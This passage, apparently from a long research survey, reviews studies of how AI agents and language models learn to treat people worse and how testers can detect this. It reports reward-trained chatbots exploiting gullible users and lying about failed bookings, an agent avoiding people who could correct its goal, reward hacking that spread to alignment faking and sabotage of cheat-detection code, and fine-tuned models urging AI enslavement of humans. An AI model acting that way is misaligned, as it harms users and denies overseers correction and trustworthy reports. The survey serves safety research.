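An arbitrary trait was just as effective a cue for the harmful behaviour. In a follow-up where half the users were gameable, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from notes about gullibility. In the two conditions where users were hardest to tell apart, 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20 per cent of those with other users. The other users received bad advice because the model mistook them for gameable ones.

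After training with 2 per cent gameable users, the model scored the same as before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the tests did not reveal the problem. Adding safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. In another setting, the chatbot learned to lie about bookings that had failed. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to avoid booking requests, which tended to earn bad ratings, by talking users out of booking at all.

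The therapist's behaviour is exploitation rather than aversion, because gameable users gave it high ratings. But similar training could produce an aversion to users who rate harshly. Suppose 5 per cent of users give the lowest rating whatever the chatbot writes. They would account for 80 per cent of the worst-rated sixteenth of conversations, so training would push the chatbot away from its usual replies to them, however good those replies were. If harsh raters tended to use certain slang, other people who used it might get worse replies too. Williams and colleagues didn't test this, and they simulated all their users, so the study doesn't show how common such effects are in real products.

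### An agent that avoids being corrected

An agent that learns its reward while it acts may be able to choose whom to ask, or whether to ask anyone, unlike a chatbot in training, which doesn't choose who rates it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), use the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. A child with the banking goal gets a reward of 10 for succeeding as a banker, and a child with the medical goal gets a reward of 1 for succeeding as a doctor. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child can choose its goal by choosing which parent to ask. It will ask the mother even if doing so reduces its reward by 1, because 9 is still more than 1.

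The paper defines two properties that a learning process should have:

- It is *unriggable* if the reward function the agent can expect to end up with, averaged over the possible outcomes, is the same whatever the agent does.
- It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the agent's actions can reveal but not change. In symbols, P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), where R is a reward function, h is the agent's history and the sum is over possible worlds μ.

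If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because the child would get the same answer from either one. If each parent's answer is instead an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because the child has an even chance of each goal whichever parent it asks. But it is still influenceable, because the child's choice of parent determines the goal whenever the parents disagree.

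Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still lead to very bad behavior. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Each reward function remains equally likely, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap and then loses on purpose, because losing is easier than winning.

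In a small grid experiment, an agent learned to avoid people who would have told it what to do. Money lay one step north of the agent, a stethoscope one step south, its father one step west and its mother two steps east. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. Until the agent asked a parent which goal to pursue, its reward was an even mixture of the two goals, so going straight to the money was worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope was worth only 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The agent took the money without asking, although it knew that both parents would say "doctor". Under that goal, it scored −0.1, whereas going directly to the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

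This is an instrumental aversion to the people who can correct the agent. The agent avoided these parents because their answer would have made the money worthless to it. They would never have stopped it from doing anything, whereas the warehouse robot stayed indoors because a person might cut its trip short. A developer who looked only at the agent's estimate of its reward would see 4.9 and think the agent was doing well. In a workplace, an agent like this might avoid everyone with the authority to correct it, or take its questions only to the most lenient manager.

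Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the goal as whatever people would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default plan, such as going straight to the mother. Avoiding her then has no effect on the goal, and in the experiment an agent designed this way went directly to the stethoscope. But developers must decide in advance whose answer counts and what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so developers who want to keep correcting an agent's goal may also give it a reason to avoid them.

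Developers who finish the reward model before they train the chatbot avoid this problem during that training, because the chatbot cannot change the reward model. A related problem could arise if they keep training the chatbot on user feedback. Suppose a fifth of users rate the chatbot 3 out of 10 and the rest rate it 8, for an average of 7. If the harsh fifth stop using it, the average rises to 8 even though its replies are no better. Training on average ratings over several months would therefore reward the chatbot for driving those users away, while training that scores each conversation separately would not.

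## Dispositions towards people in language-model agents

Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already learned the concept of a person and been trained on a huge amount of writing in which people praise, fear, cheat and exclude one another. It can therefore produce contempt for humans that reinforcement learning never rewarded, whereas a robot that starts from random weights can come to avoid people only through its encounters with them.

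Most experiments on this record a model's answers to questions rather than its choices in tasks that affect people. The attitudes a model states are fairly weak evidence of how it will act. It may write that humans are inferior and still do everything its users ask, or always profess fairness and still rank human applicants last.

### Pretraining as a prior

A language model gives every possible reply some probability before it receives any reward. Reinforcement learning, including with a learned reward, then reweights those probabilities by roughly exp(β × r), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly it affects the result. The original probabilities come mostly from pretraining, so pretraining acts as the innate prior for later training.

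Suppose a model that handles complaints starts out writing a patient reply 90 per cent of the time, a brusque one 9.9 per cent and a contemptuous one 0.1 per cent. If all three earn the same reward, training doesn't change these shares. But if the company rewards closed cases, and contemptuous replies earn 1 point more because they make customers give up, their share rises to 13 per cent at β = 5 and 96 per cent at β = 10. An untrained network would almost never produce a coherent contemptuous sentence, so the same reward would have almost nothing to reinforce.

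Pretraining may also affect how broadly an agent generalizes from its experience with particular people. A language model already has a concept of humans from pretraining, while a robot has to learn one from features such as faces and yellow jackets. Bad outcomes with a few users could therefore more easily change how a language model treats humans in general.

*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that pretraining gives models group loyalties. The researchers gave 77 models openings such as "We are" to complete. Nearly all the base models, which have only been pretrained, favoured the group that "we" referred to and disparaged other groups. Some of the models with further training did the same, which suggests that such training can weaken the tendency but doesn't reliably remove it.

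Human writing also includes many stories in which machines turn on their makers. A model that can continue such a story can write the machine's part, but it is harder to know whether these stories affect what the model does when nobody has asked for one. Højmark and colleagues trained o3 on invented documents, which changed how often it broke a promise. Training text can therefore affect a model's behavior, but those documents described what a grader rewards, not how machines feel about people.

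### Agents that favour their own group

People favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. In 1970 the psychologist Henri Tajfel described experiments in which schoolboys, split into groups on a trivial pretext, gave more to members of their own group. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the experiment for 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model.

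Each agent divided points between two other participants by choosing one of 13 columns in a table, where the top row showed one recipient's points and the bottom row showed the other's. The agent received nothing from its own choice and knew only which group each recipient belonged to. When the recipients came from different groups, the top row belonged to the member of the agent's own group, so a lower-numbered column meant more favouritism. In one table, column 7 gave both recipients 12 points, column 4 gave them 15 and 9, and column 1 gave them 18 and 6.

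The researchers used three families of table, which differ in how much the other recipient loses when an agent favours one. In the equal-penalty family, when one recipient gains 1 point, the other loses 1. In the double-penalty family, when one gains 2, the other typically loses 4, and in the half-penalty family, when one gains 4, the other typically loses 2. As a baseline, agents also divided points between two members of the same group.

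The figures below are the average column chosen.

| Family of table | Own group against other agents | Two recipients from the same group of agents | Own group against humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-penalty | 4.67 | 6.72 to 6.78 | 6.73 |
| Equal-penalty | 4.17 | 6.84 to 6.88 | 6.72 |
| Half-penalty | 2.84 | 6.47 to 6.78 | 6.95 |

Favouritism among agents was substantial. In the equal-penalty table, their average choice was 4.17, close to the column that gives 15 points to the agent's own group and 9 to the other. The favouritism grew as the agents made more decisions and stored notes about them. When the researchers swapped the two rows, the choices moved to the other end of the table, so the agents weren't just picking low numbers.

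The half-penalty result may exaggerate the effect. In that table, column 7 gives each recipient −2, a total of −4, while column 1 gives 19 and −14, a total of 5. An agent that wanted to hand out more points overall therefore had a reason to move away from the middle column, and even a slight loyalty could then decide which recipient it favoured. The double-penalty table doesn't have this problem, because strong favouritism there reduces the total.

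When the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human (last column of the table), the favouritism disappeared. The agents divided points between their own group and humans about as evenly as between two members of the same group, and the small remaining differences weren't statistically significant. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which holds back its usual favouritism towards its own group.

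The researchers also argue that this restraint is fragile because it depends on the agents believing that the others are human. When they altered the agents' profiles or memories to make them falsely believe that no real people were taking part, the favouritism returned. This shows that the restraint depends on belief, but an agent that has been misled isn't in the same position as one that is unsure. Agents that deal with strangers by email will often be unsure, and this experiment doesn't measure how they would behave.

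It is also unclear whose loyalty the experiment measured, because the instructions told each agent that it was a pupil at a boarding school, with a name, hobbies and personality traits. One agent explained an extreme choice by saying that it wanted to support its classmate. GPT-4o mini's training data very probably included accounts of Tajfel's experiments with schoolboys, so the model may have been acting out what schoolchildren do in such experiments. The instructions also said that each agent's final result depended on how others allocated points to it, which gave agents a reason to want group members to look after one another. The experiment therefore doesn't show that AI agents feel solidarity with other AIs.

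This model treated agents it believed to be human more fairly than it treated other agents, which is evidence against a default aversion to humans in this model.

### A preference for machine-written text

A model can disadvantage people without any belief about who they are. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked models to recommend one of two products, papers or films. Both options were the same item, described once by a person and once by a language model. The test covered 109 products, 100 papers and 250 films. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote the model-written descriptions and also made the choices. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and never revealed who had written each description.

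Machine-written descriptions might simply be better, so the researchers also asked people to choose between the versions. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the machine-written version.

| Writer | Item | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 36 | 89 |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 61 | 78 |
| GPT-4 | Films | 58 | 70 |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 29 | 66 |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 49 | 60 |
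| GPT-3.5 | Films | 57 | 56 |

The gap is largest for products. If these models did people's shopping, a seller who wrote their own advertisement would lose 89 sales in 100 to an identical product with an advertisement by GPT-4. Laurito and colleagues warn that this could put people who don't pay for AI writing help at a disadvantage and gradually push people out of markets where AI agents do the buying.

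The human comparison is the weakest part of the study. Only 13 research assistants took part, six for each kind of item, and the researchers call the comparison preliminary. A larger or more expert group might have agreed with the models more often. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, raises the related problem that amateur advertisements may be less polished, so some of the preference could reflect quality. Yu also doubts that the bias concerns identity at all, since the models may just favor a certain style.

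Models also often pick whichever text comes first. Showing each pair in both orders keeps this habit from favouring either writer, but the habit still pulls the overall score towards 50 per cent, which can hide a preference. Suppose a model picks the first text 80 per cent of the time regardless of content and otherwise picks the machine-written one nine times in ten. Overall, it picks the machine-written text 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90 = 58 per cent of the time, despite its strong preference when content matters. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the original data and found that order alone decided a median of 40 per cent of items in the runs that recorded order.

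Żatuchin mainly tested whether each model favoured its own writing. A model that recognised and rewarded its own prose should choose it more often than the model's general taste and the text's general appeal would predict. Across all three kinds of item, the extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test had a 97 per cent chance of detecting a preference of 5 points, so a large one is unlikely. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and discloses that the answer matters to its business, but the data are public.

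Models therefore seem to share a preference for model-written text. The evidence suggests that this comes from the text's predictability rather than from loyalty to machines in general. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues in which models acting as judges gave higher scores to text they found easy to predict, whoever had written it, and model-written prose tends to be easy for models to predict. Loyalty to machines would have raised the scores of work labelled as machine-made, but when researchers labelled creative work as human or machine-made, models marked down the work with the machine label, and did so more than people did.

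The preference also appears in hiring. In an experiment described by the University of Maryland (2026), models acting as recruiters favoured AI-written résumés over human-written ones, especially for business jobs such as sales and accounting. They also tended to favour résumés they had written over those written by other models, but by a smaller and less consistent margin.

By the definitions used here, this is closer to a bias against a style than a class aversion to humans, because someone can avoid it by having a chatbot rewrite their résumé. But most text that hasn't been through a model comes from people, so the style is a good proxy for the class, and applicants who write unaided are still disadvantaged. Of the language-model experiments in this section, this one is also the closest to ordinary use, because people already ask models to recommend products and rank applicants.

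### Unequal values for different people

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure what models value. They showed a model two short descriptions of states of the world and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answer A or B. After many such questions, they gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ² that best explained the answers:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

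Φ converts the scaled difference into a probability. If x is worth 1 more than y and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick x 84 per cent of the time. Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x.

To compare how a model valued different groups of people, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people saved and fitted a curve for each group, U(N) = a ln N + b. They used the curves to calculate how many lives in one country the model valued as much as one life in another. GPT-4o valued about 10 American lives as much as one Japanese life. It valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. It also appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some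 people. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

A model whose choices depend little on the number of people can produce one of these alarming ratios from a mild preference between two words. If two countries have curves with the same slope a, the exchange rate is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a). A ratio of 10 therefore requires a gap of 2.3 between the curves when the slope is 1, but only 0.58 when the slope is 0.25. At variances of 0.5, the model with the steeper slope would save one Japanese person over one American 99 per cent of the time, and the other would do so 72 per cent of the time.

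These rates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. The original question can sound like a choice between two pieces of good news, since it leaves out that the people in the other option will die. When one critic reran the experiment with both consequences stated, GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 to 1.7 American lives per Japanese life, and from 5.9 to 1.4 Christian lives per atheist life. The paper's lead author replied that the question was meant to compare states of the world, so different wording could reasonably give different values. He added that letting models reason before answering brought the rates much closer to 1.

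The same critic questioned the finding that GPT-4o is selfish. In a smaller test, GPT-4o mini valued extra years of healthy life for "you" far more than for "you (an AI assistant…)". The model seems not to have interpreted "you" as an AI by default. If so, part of the apparent preference for AIs over people came from the word "you", which usually refers to a person.

A later rerun of the method on newer models found large gaps by race in most of them, usually with white people valued least. Claude Haiku 4.5 also ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest of the immigration categories and "illegal aliens" second from bottom. The two phrases refer to the same people, so this result is hard to interpret as an attitude to any actual group. The model may be reacting to the tone the words had in its training texts.

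These problems are common in surveys of models. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether survey answers reflect a stable property of the model or the design of the test, and found serious limits to such surveys. A model's one-letter answer to a life-and-death question is also weak evidence of what it would do in a hospital, where it would have much more information.

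Newer work with moral dilemmas finds smaller differences. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports how often models decided in favour of people from each of five groups, minus how often they decided against them, in dilemmas that didn't state the consequences.

| Model | Least favoured group | Most favoured group | White people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hispanic, −4.1 points | Muslim, +7.3 | +2.2 |
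| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Hispanic, −15.8 | Muslim, +3.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Black, −6.7 | Muslim, +4.8 | −3.5 |

The margins of error on the underlying rates run from about 2 to 5 points, so several of these differences could be due to chance, but DeepSeek's figure for Hispanic people is too large for chance to explain. The table also doesn't match the ranking by race from the forced choices. Claude slightly favoured white people here, and the other two models disfavoured some other group more than white people. If each model had one fixed scale of human worth, the two methods should agree more closely.

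Unequal treatment isn't always evidence of bias. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) finds that models set different compensation for an hour's delay depending on the country. Some variation is reasonable because wages and living costs differ, though people could also object to valuing someone's time less because they live somewhere poor. The paper doesn't assess which approach is fairer. A model that pays a Norwegian more than a Kenyan for the same delay may be accurately reflecting wages without being averse to either.

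### Hostility after training on insecure code

In the experiments so far, researchers examined models without training them further. In 2025 Betley and colleagues showed that a small amount of further training can make a model express hostility to humans, even if none of the new training data is about humans. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) builds on their work and describes the main results.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on conversations in which an assistant supplied code with security vulnerabilities. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic answers to unrelated questions, including statements that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It was strongest in GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

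In this supervised training, the models learned to copy example answers. They received no reward, and nobody interrupted, thwarted or mistreated them. Mechanisms that depend on bad experiences with people therefore cannot explain the result.

Two control experiments narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code didn't become hostile, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the hostility. Models trained on insecure code also didn't become hostile when the conversations gave the code an educational purpose. Its flaws were similar to those in the code that made models hostile, so the difference came from what writing the code implied about the assistant.

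A simple calculation shows why that could matter. Suppose pretraining and safety training leave a model 99 per cent likely to write as a conscientious assistant and 1 per cent likely to write as an unscrupulous one. The conscientious assistant leaves a security hole in its code 1 per cent of the time and the unscrupulous one 50 per cent of the time. If fine-tuning works like inferring who is writing, one insecure example raises the probability of the unscrupulous assistant from 1 to 34 per cent, and a second raises it to 96 per cent. If a teacher has asked for flawed code, both assistants are equally likely to supply it, so the probability stays at 1 per cent. Fine-tuning changes weights in small steps and doesn't literally apply this rule, but the calculation reproduces the pattern in the controls.

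On this account, a model that learns to write insecure code also becomes hostile to humans because human writing associates the two traits. People who write about treacherous machines tend to make them contemptuous of humanity as well. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead emphasises the erosion of a model's earlier safety training. The two accounts are compatible, because a model that loses its safety training becomes more likely to write as any of the characters the training had suppressed. But the controls show that the erosion depends on what the new examples imply.

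The hostile answers show what attitudes a model will express about humans, which is already a problem in a product that talks to the public. They don't show that the model would pass over a human job applicant or avoid asking a person for help.

### When reward does the training

Reward can have a similar effect. In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, a model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. The researchers first trained a pretrained model on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, such as making a program report that it had passed its tests. They then rewarded the model for passing the tests in coding tasks where these tricks worked.

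Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to passing tests. It pretended to share its developers' aims, went along with malicious requests, and sometimes sabotaged code meant to detect cheating. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations then improved its answers in chat but left much of the misbehaviour in tasks where it acted as an agent, which testing in chat alone would have missed.

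This goes beyond the insecure-code result because the training used reward, as real developers' training does, and because the model took harmful actions as well as making harmful statements. It is less clear whether the model had an aversion to people. Sabotaging a tool for detecting cheats protects the cheating, so the sabotage could be instrumental, like the warehouse robot's locked gate. To establish an aversion, an experimenter would have to show that the model treated humans worse than it treated other agents in the same role, and these tests weren't designed to do that.

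Cheating doesn't always spread so widely. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found little sign of any broader disposition after a model learned to exploit its scoring. The two studies trained their models differently, and it isn't obvious which difference was responsible, though one candidate is what the model had learned before reinforcement learning began. The meaning of the cheating also seems to matter. In Anthropic's study, telling the model in its training prompt that cheating was acceptable largely stopped the spread, much as the educational setting did for insecure code.

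### A character, an imitation or a payoff

A model might disfavour people because it is playing a character or copying human prejudice, or because it has been rewarded for disfavouring them. Each explanation fits different results.

Imitation explains the group loyalties well. They appear in base models before any reward, and the agents in the points experiment were told they were schoolchildren and behaved like them. Mazeika and colleagues also suspect that pretraining data explain why larger models' values become more alike. But imitation doesn't explain the product-description results well. The models chose machine-written text 89 per cent of the time and the human raters only 36 per cent, so the models can't have copied this preference from people. A better explanation is that the models favour the kind of prose they are familiar with, which isn't really a social attitude.

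The most convincing explanation for emergent misalignment is that the model takes on a character. This explains why unrelated attitudes change together, and why training on the same code does no harm when the assistant has an innocent reason to write it. It also suggests that such a disposition may depend on the situation. GPT-4o mini stopped favouring its own group as soon as it read that the others were human, without any training. A disposition that one sentence can remove is barely stable enough to count as an aversion. Some dispositions are more persistent, since Anthropic's model still misbehaved as an agent after a round of safety training.

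Most of the evidence that agents learn aversions through reward comes from elsewhere. Williams and colleagues' chatbot therapist learned to treat one kind of user worse because doing so earned good ratings, which shows that reward can teach a language model to discriminate between people. Biases in reward models could teach it the same thing less noticeably. But none of the experiments in this section rewarded a model for disfavouring humans as a class. Anthropic's model was rewarded for cheating, but that doesn't explain why it also went along with malicious requests that earned no reward.

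The most plausible explanation of that study's result is that pretraining had already associated cheating with other kinds of bad behaviour, so rewarding cheating strengthened them all. An aversion to people could arise in the same way. Suppose a coding agent loses reward whenever it waits for a person to approve its work. It could learn only that waiting reduces reward, and would then skip approval wherever it could. But human writing also includes many characters who evade supervision because they despise their supervisors. Skipping approval fits these characters too, so the same reward would strengthen both the habit of skipping approval and the tendency to act like them. An agent that had become more like them might treat people badly even in jobs that needed nobody's approval.

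## How to detect a learned aversion

Suppose an agent accepts 40 per cent of requests from people and 70 per cent of requests from other programs. The gap could come from an aversion to people, or from people sending harder requests. For example, the agent might accept 80 per cent of easy requests and 30 per cent of hard ones, whoever sends them. If 80 per cent of people's requests are hard, it accepts 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40 per cent of them. If only 20 per cent of the programs' requests are hard, it accepts 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 70 per cent of those, so the difference in difficulty explains the whole gap.

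A second agent ignores difficulty and decides only by the sender's label. It accepts 40 per cent of requests with a human label and 70 per cent of requests with a program label, the same totals as the first agent. To tell the two agents apart, a tester can run a swap test, sending every request twice in separate sessions and changing only the label. The first agent accepts equally often under both labels, while the second's acceptance rate is 30 percentage points lower under the human label.

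Someone with only the logs could compare requests of the same difficulty, and would find that the first agent accepts 80 per cent of easy human requests and the second accepts 40 per cent. But this works only if somebody recorded the difficulty, and human requests may also differ in ways nobody recorded. A swap avoids both problems because it keeps the difficulty and any unrecorded features the same.

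### Swapping the label

Many agents answer the same request differently on different occasions, so some decisions will flip between the two labels by chance. An aversion shows up as more flips in one direction than in the other. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gives a useful rule for how large a difference a test can find. The smallest change it will detect 80 per cent of the time is 2.8 standard errors. For a swap test with n pairs, of which a share d flips, this comes to roughly

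2.8 × √(d/n)

If a tenth of the decisions flip, a test with 200 pairs can detect a gap of about 6 points, and detecting a 3-point gap takes about 870 pairs. If a company tests only 50 pairs and sees no difference, that is weak evidence that there is no gap.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the procedure for seven language models that screened job, loan and university applications. One language model read 30 sample applications and proposed traits that might matter. Another rewrote each application in two versions, one with more of the trait and one with less, and the program counted how often the decision changed between them. In the hiring task, several models favoured women and applicants with names common among Black Americans, mostly by 3 to 5 points. For a third of the biases the program flagged, the 95 per cent confidence interval includes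 zero, so a few may not be real.

The study also shows why asking a model for its reasons is a poor test. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when an added sentence gave them a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12 per cent of the cases where its decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the applicant's debts an insurmountable concern in one version and said good credit outweighed them in the other.

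A swap test can mislead because its result may depend on how the tester signals a person's group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race by name, by dialect, by earlier conversation or by stating it outright. Changes in the models' answers correlated at about 0.98 between Black and White users signalled in the same way, but only about 0.66 between users of the same race signalled in different ways. How the researchers signalled race therefore mattered more than which race they signalled. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, the apparent bias favoured Black users with some signals and went against them with others.

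The request-handling agent could likewise ignore the sender field and react to spelling mistakes, which programs rarely make. It would pass a test that swapped only the field, but people would still get worse service. The models that preferred machine-written product descriptions are a real example. In other experiments, models gave work lower marks when it was labeled as machine-made, so a test that swapped labels would have pointed to the opposite bias.

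The agent also has to believe the label. In their experiment on dividing points, Wang and colleagues asked agents to estimate the probability that at least one counterpart was a real person. Any test that swaps "human" and "program" needs a similar check, because an agent that thinks every label is part of a simulation may treat both the same.

Even a perfect swap test can't distinguish statistical from taste-based discrimination, because an agent that discriminates in either way responds to the group label. To tell them apart, the tester has to change the outcomes the agent gets from interacting with each group.

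### Equal payoffs

The tester can distinguish a taste from statistical discrimination by making both groups equally rewarding. In the partner-choice game, once purple partners cooperate as often as teal ones, a statistical discriminator loses its preference, while an agent whose taste lowers the value of a purple partner by 0.5 still picks teal. The agent must also learn of the change, or its outdated belief will look like a taste.

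Even when two groups have equal averages, unequal treatment may not show an aversion. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes a model by the economist Edmund Phelps, in which an employer infers a worker's productivity from an imperfect signal and the worker's group. Suppose teal and purple applicants both average 50, but a test is less reliable for purple applicants. The employer therefore moves its estimate 80 per cent of the way from 50 to a teal applicant's score, but only 40 per cent of the way to a purple applicant's. If one applicant from each group scores 70, the employer estimates 66 for the teal applicant and 58 for the purple one, even though the groups are equally good on average and the employer has no preference for either.

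The order reverses for weak applicants. At a score of 30, the estimates are 34 for the teal applicant and 42 for the purple one. A preference for teal would lower the purple applicant's chances at every score, so it can't explain the reversal alone.

A tester can also vary how much the agent knows about each individual. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026), an audit of 29 language models, found that the models favoured female and Black candidates overall and penalised disabled ones. It also found that they penalised candidates from marginalised groups more heavily when an application contained no signs of productivity. This matches what statistical discrimination predicts, since an employer with no other information about a candidate judges them by their group.

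### Reversing which group is reliable

The tester can go further and make purple the better colour. If 60 per cent of purple partners cooperate and 50 per cent of teal ones do, a purple partner is worth 1.8 and a teal one 1.5. A statistical discriminator switches to purple once it has learned the new rates. The agent with a taste against purple values purple at 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3 and stays with teal.

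A large reversal would hide the taste, because if 80 per cent of purple partners cooperated, the second agent would value them at 1.9 and switch too. Raising the purple rate in small steps works better, since the point where the agent switches shows how strong the taste is as well as whether it exists. This agent switches when the rate passes 67 per cent, so purple partners have to be 17 percentage points more reliable before it will pick them.

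After a reversal, an agent that judges partners only by their conduct will also choose more purple partners, because more of them are reliable. It could be mistaken for a statistical discriminator that had updated. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues avoided this confusion in the boat race by measuring their discrimination index among bots whose colour was unrelated to their conduct.

### Forcing contact

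If a preference persists after either of these tests, it may only be because the agent never met the improved group. A tester can fix this by forcing the agent to meet that group. The office robot that stopped asking for help after one bad outcome values asking at −0.25, but the true value is 1. If a tester makes it ask, each request moves its estimate halfway towards the outcome, so the estimate averages 0.38 after one forced request and 0.69 after two. Most such robots will soon ask without being forced.

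Now suppose the robot's reward also includes a penalty of 2 for being near people. Asking then earns it −1 on average, and its estimate settles around −1 however long the tester continues. Avoidance that persists after a lot of contact is the best behavioural evidence of a taste, because the agent has had many chances to correct its beliefs.

The amount of contact needed depends on the agent's prior. The agent that started from Beta(1,9) needed eight good meetings before it would accept one voluntarily. A tester who stopped after five would mistake a belief that was slow to change for a taste against strangers. Forced contact can also produce the aversion it is meant to measure. If the forced meetings make the robot late for its other work, the robot may learn that people reduce its reward. Because learning during the test changes the agent, the tester should work on a copy. A language model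 with fixed weights can learn from contact only through what stays in its conversation or notes.

When nobody can run an experiment, the only evidence may be records of past decisions. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) proposes comparing two decision-makers whose choices are consistent with shared beliefs. If one approves more applicants from one group and the other approves more from a second group, beliefs can't explain the difference, so taste probably does. The comparison can't detect a taste that both decision-makers share, as two copies of one agent normally would.

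### Reading values and inputs

Behavioural tests examine only what the agent does, but a developer can also inspect its internals, and in the simplest agents can read an aversion directly from the stored values. A Q-learning robot stores one value for driving past a person and another for driving past a crate of the same size. If the value for the person is lower, the developer can compare it with the reward that passing people actually brings. The aversion seems to reflect an accurate prediction if the two match, but a value that is too low suggests bad luck or a bad prior.

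An agent that adjusts its policy directly may not estimate values. Some of these agents, including those trained with A2C, have a second network that estimates values, but it is used only to guide learning, and the agent chooses actions using the policy alone. The value network could therefore assign people a high value even if the policy leads the agent to avoid them.

Attribution divides an output among the inputs that produced it. The load-carrying robot values partners at 3 − 2.88 × colour − 0.58 × record. For an unreliable purple partner, whose record signal is 0.2, colour lowers the estimate by 2.88 and the record lowers it by 0.12. Colour therefore accounts for 96 per cent of the reduction, although the partner's conduct is what matters.

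In a large network, the inputs interact, so the response can't be divided neatly among them. Suppose a robot turns away if it detects either a face or a yellow jacket, and it meets somebody with both. Blanking out just one changes nothing, because the robot still detects the other. Someone who tested the robot by removing one input at a time would conclude that neither matters.

### Probes and unused concepts

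Developers can use a linear probe to look for a concept in the middle layers of a network. They record the activations, which are the numbers the network's units produce, for many inputs with a person present and many without. They then look for a weighted sum of activations that separates the two sets. If the same sum also separates new inputs, the network contains information about whether a person is present.

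A probe can detect information that the policy doesn't use. For example, a robot's network may encode people, floor tiles and the time of day, while the robot bases its route only on the floor tiles. A probe for people would succeed even though people have no effect on the route.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied whether models can tell that somebody is testing them, and found a gap between what a probe detects in a model and what the model writes. In six open models, they built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that said either "You are talking to a real user" or "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Given one prompt from a test and one from ordinary use, the probe at its best layer told them apart more than 70 per cent of the time in every model. But its scores barely predicted whether a model would write remarks suggesting that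 it was in a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most models a random direction predicted them as well as the probe did. This is partly because such remarks were rare, and at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs contained none.

The researchers then pushed the activations of four models along the probe's direction. In the models they report on, writing about being tested rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. So adding a direction can change behaviour even if that direction explains little of what the model ordinarily does. If adding a "people are present" direction makes a robot flee, the direction can cause avoidance, but it may not be what was causing the robot's usual detours.

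### Changing what the network sees

A more careful experiment replaces a network's activations with others that the same network produced. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, supervised by Alex Turner, did this with a 3.5-million-parameter network that another team had trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. When Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

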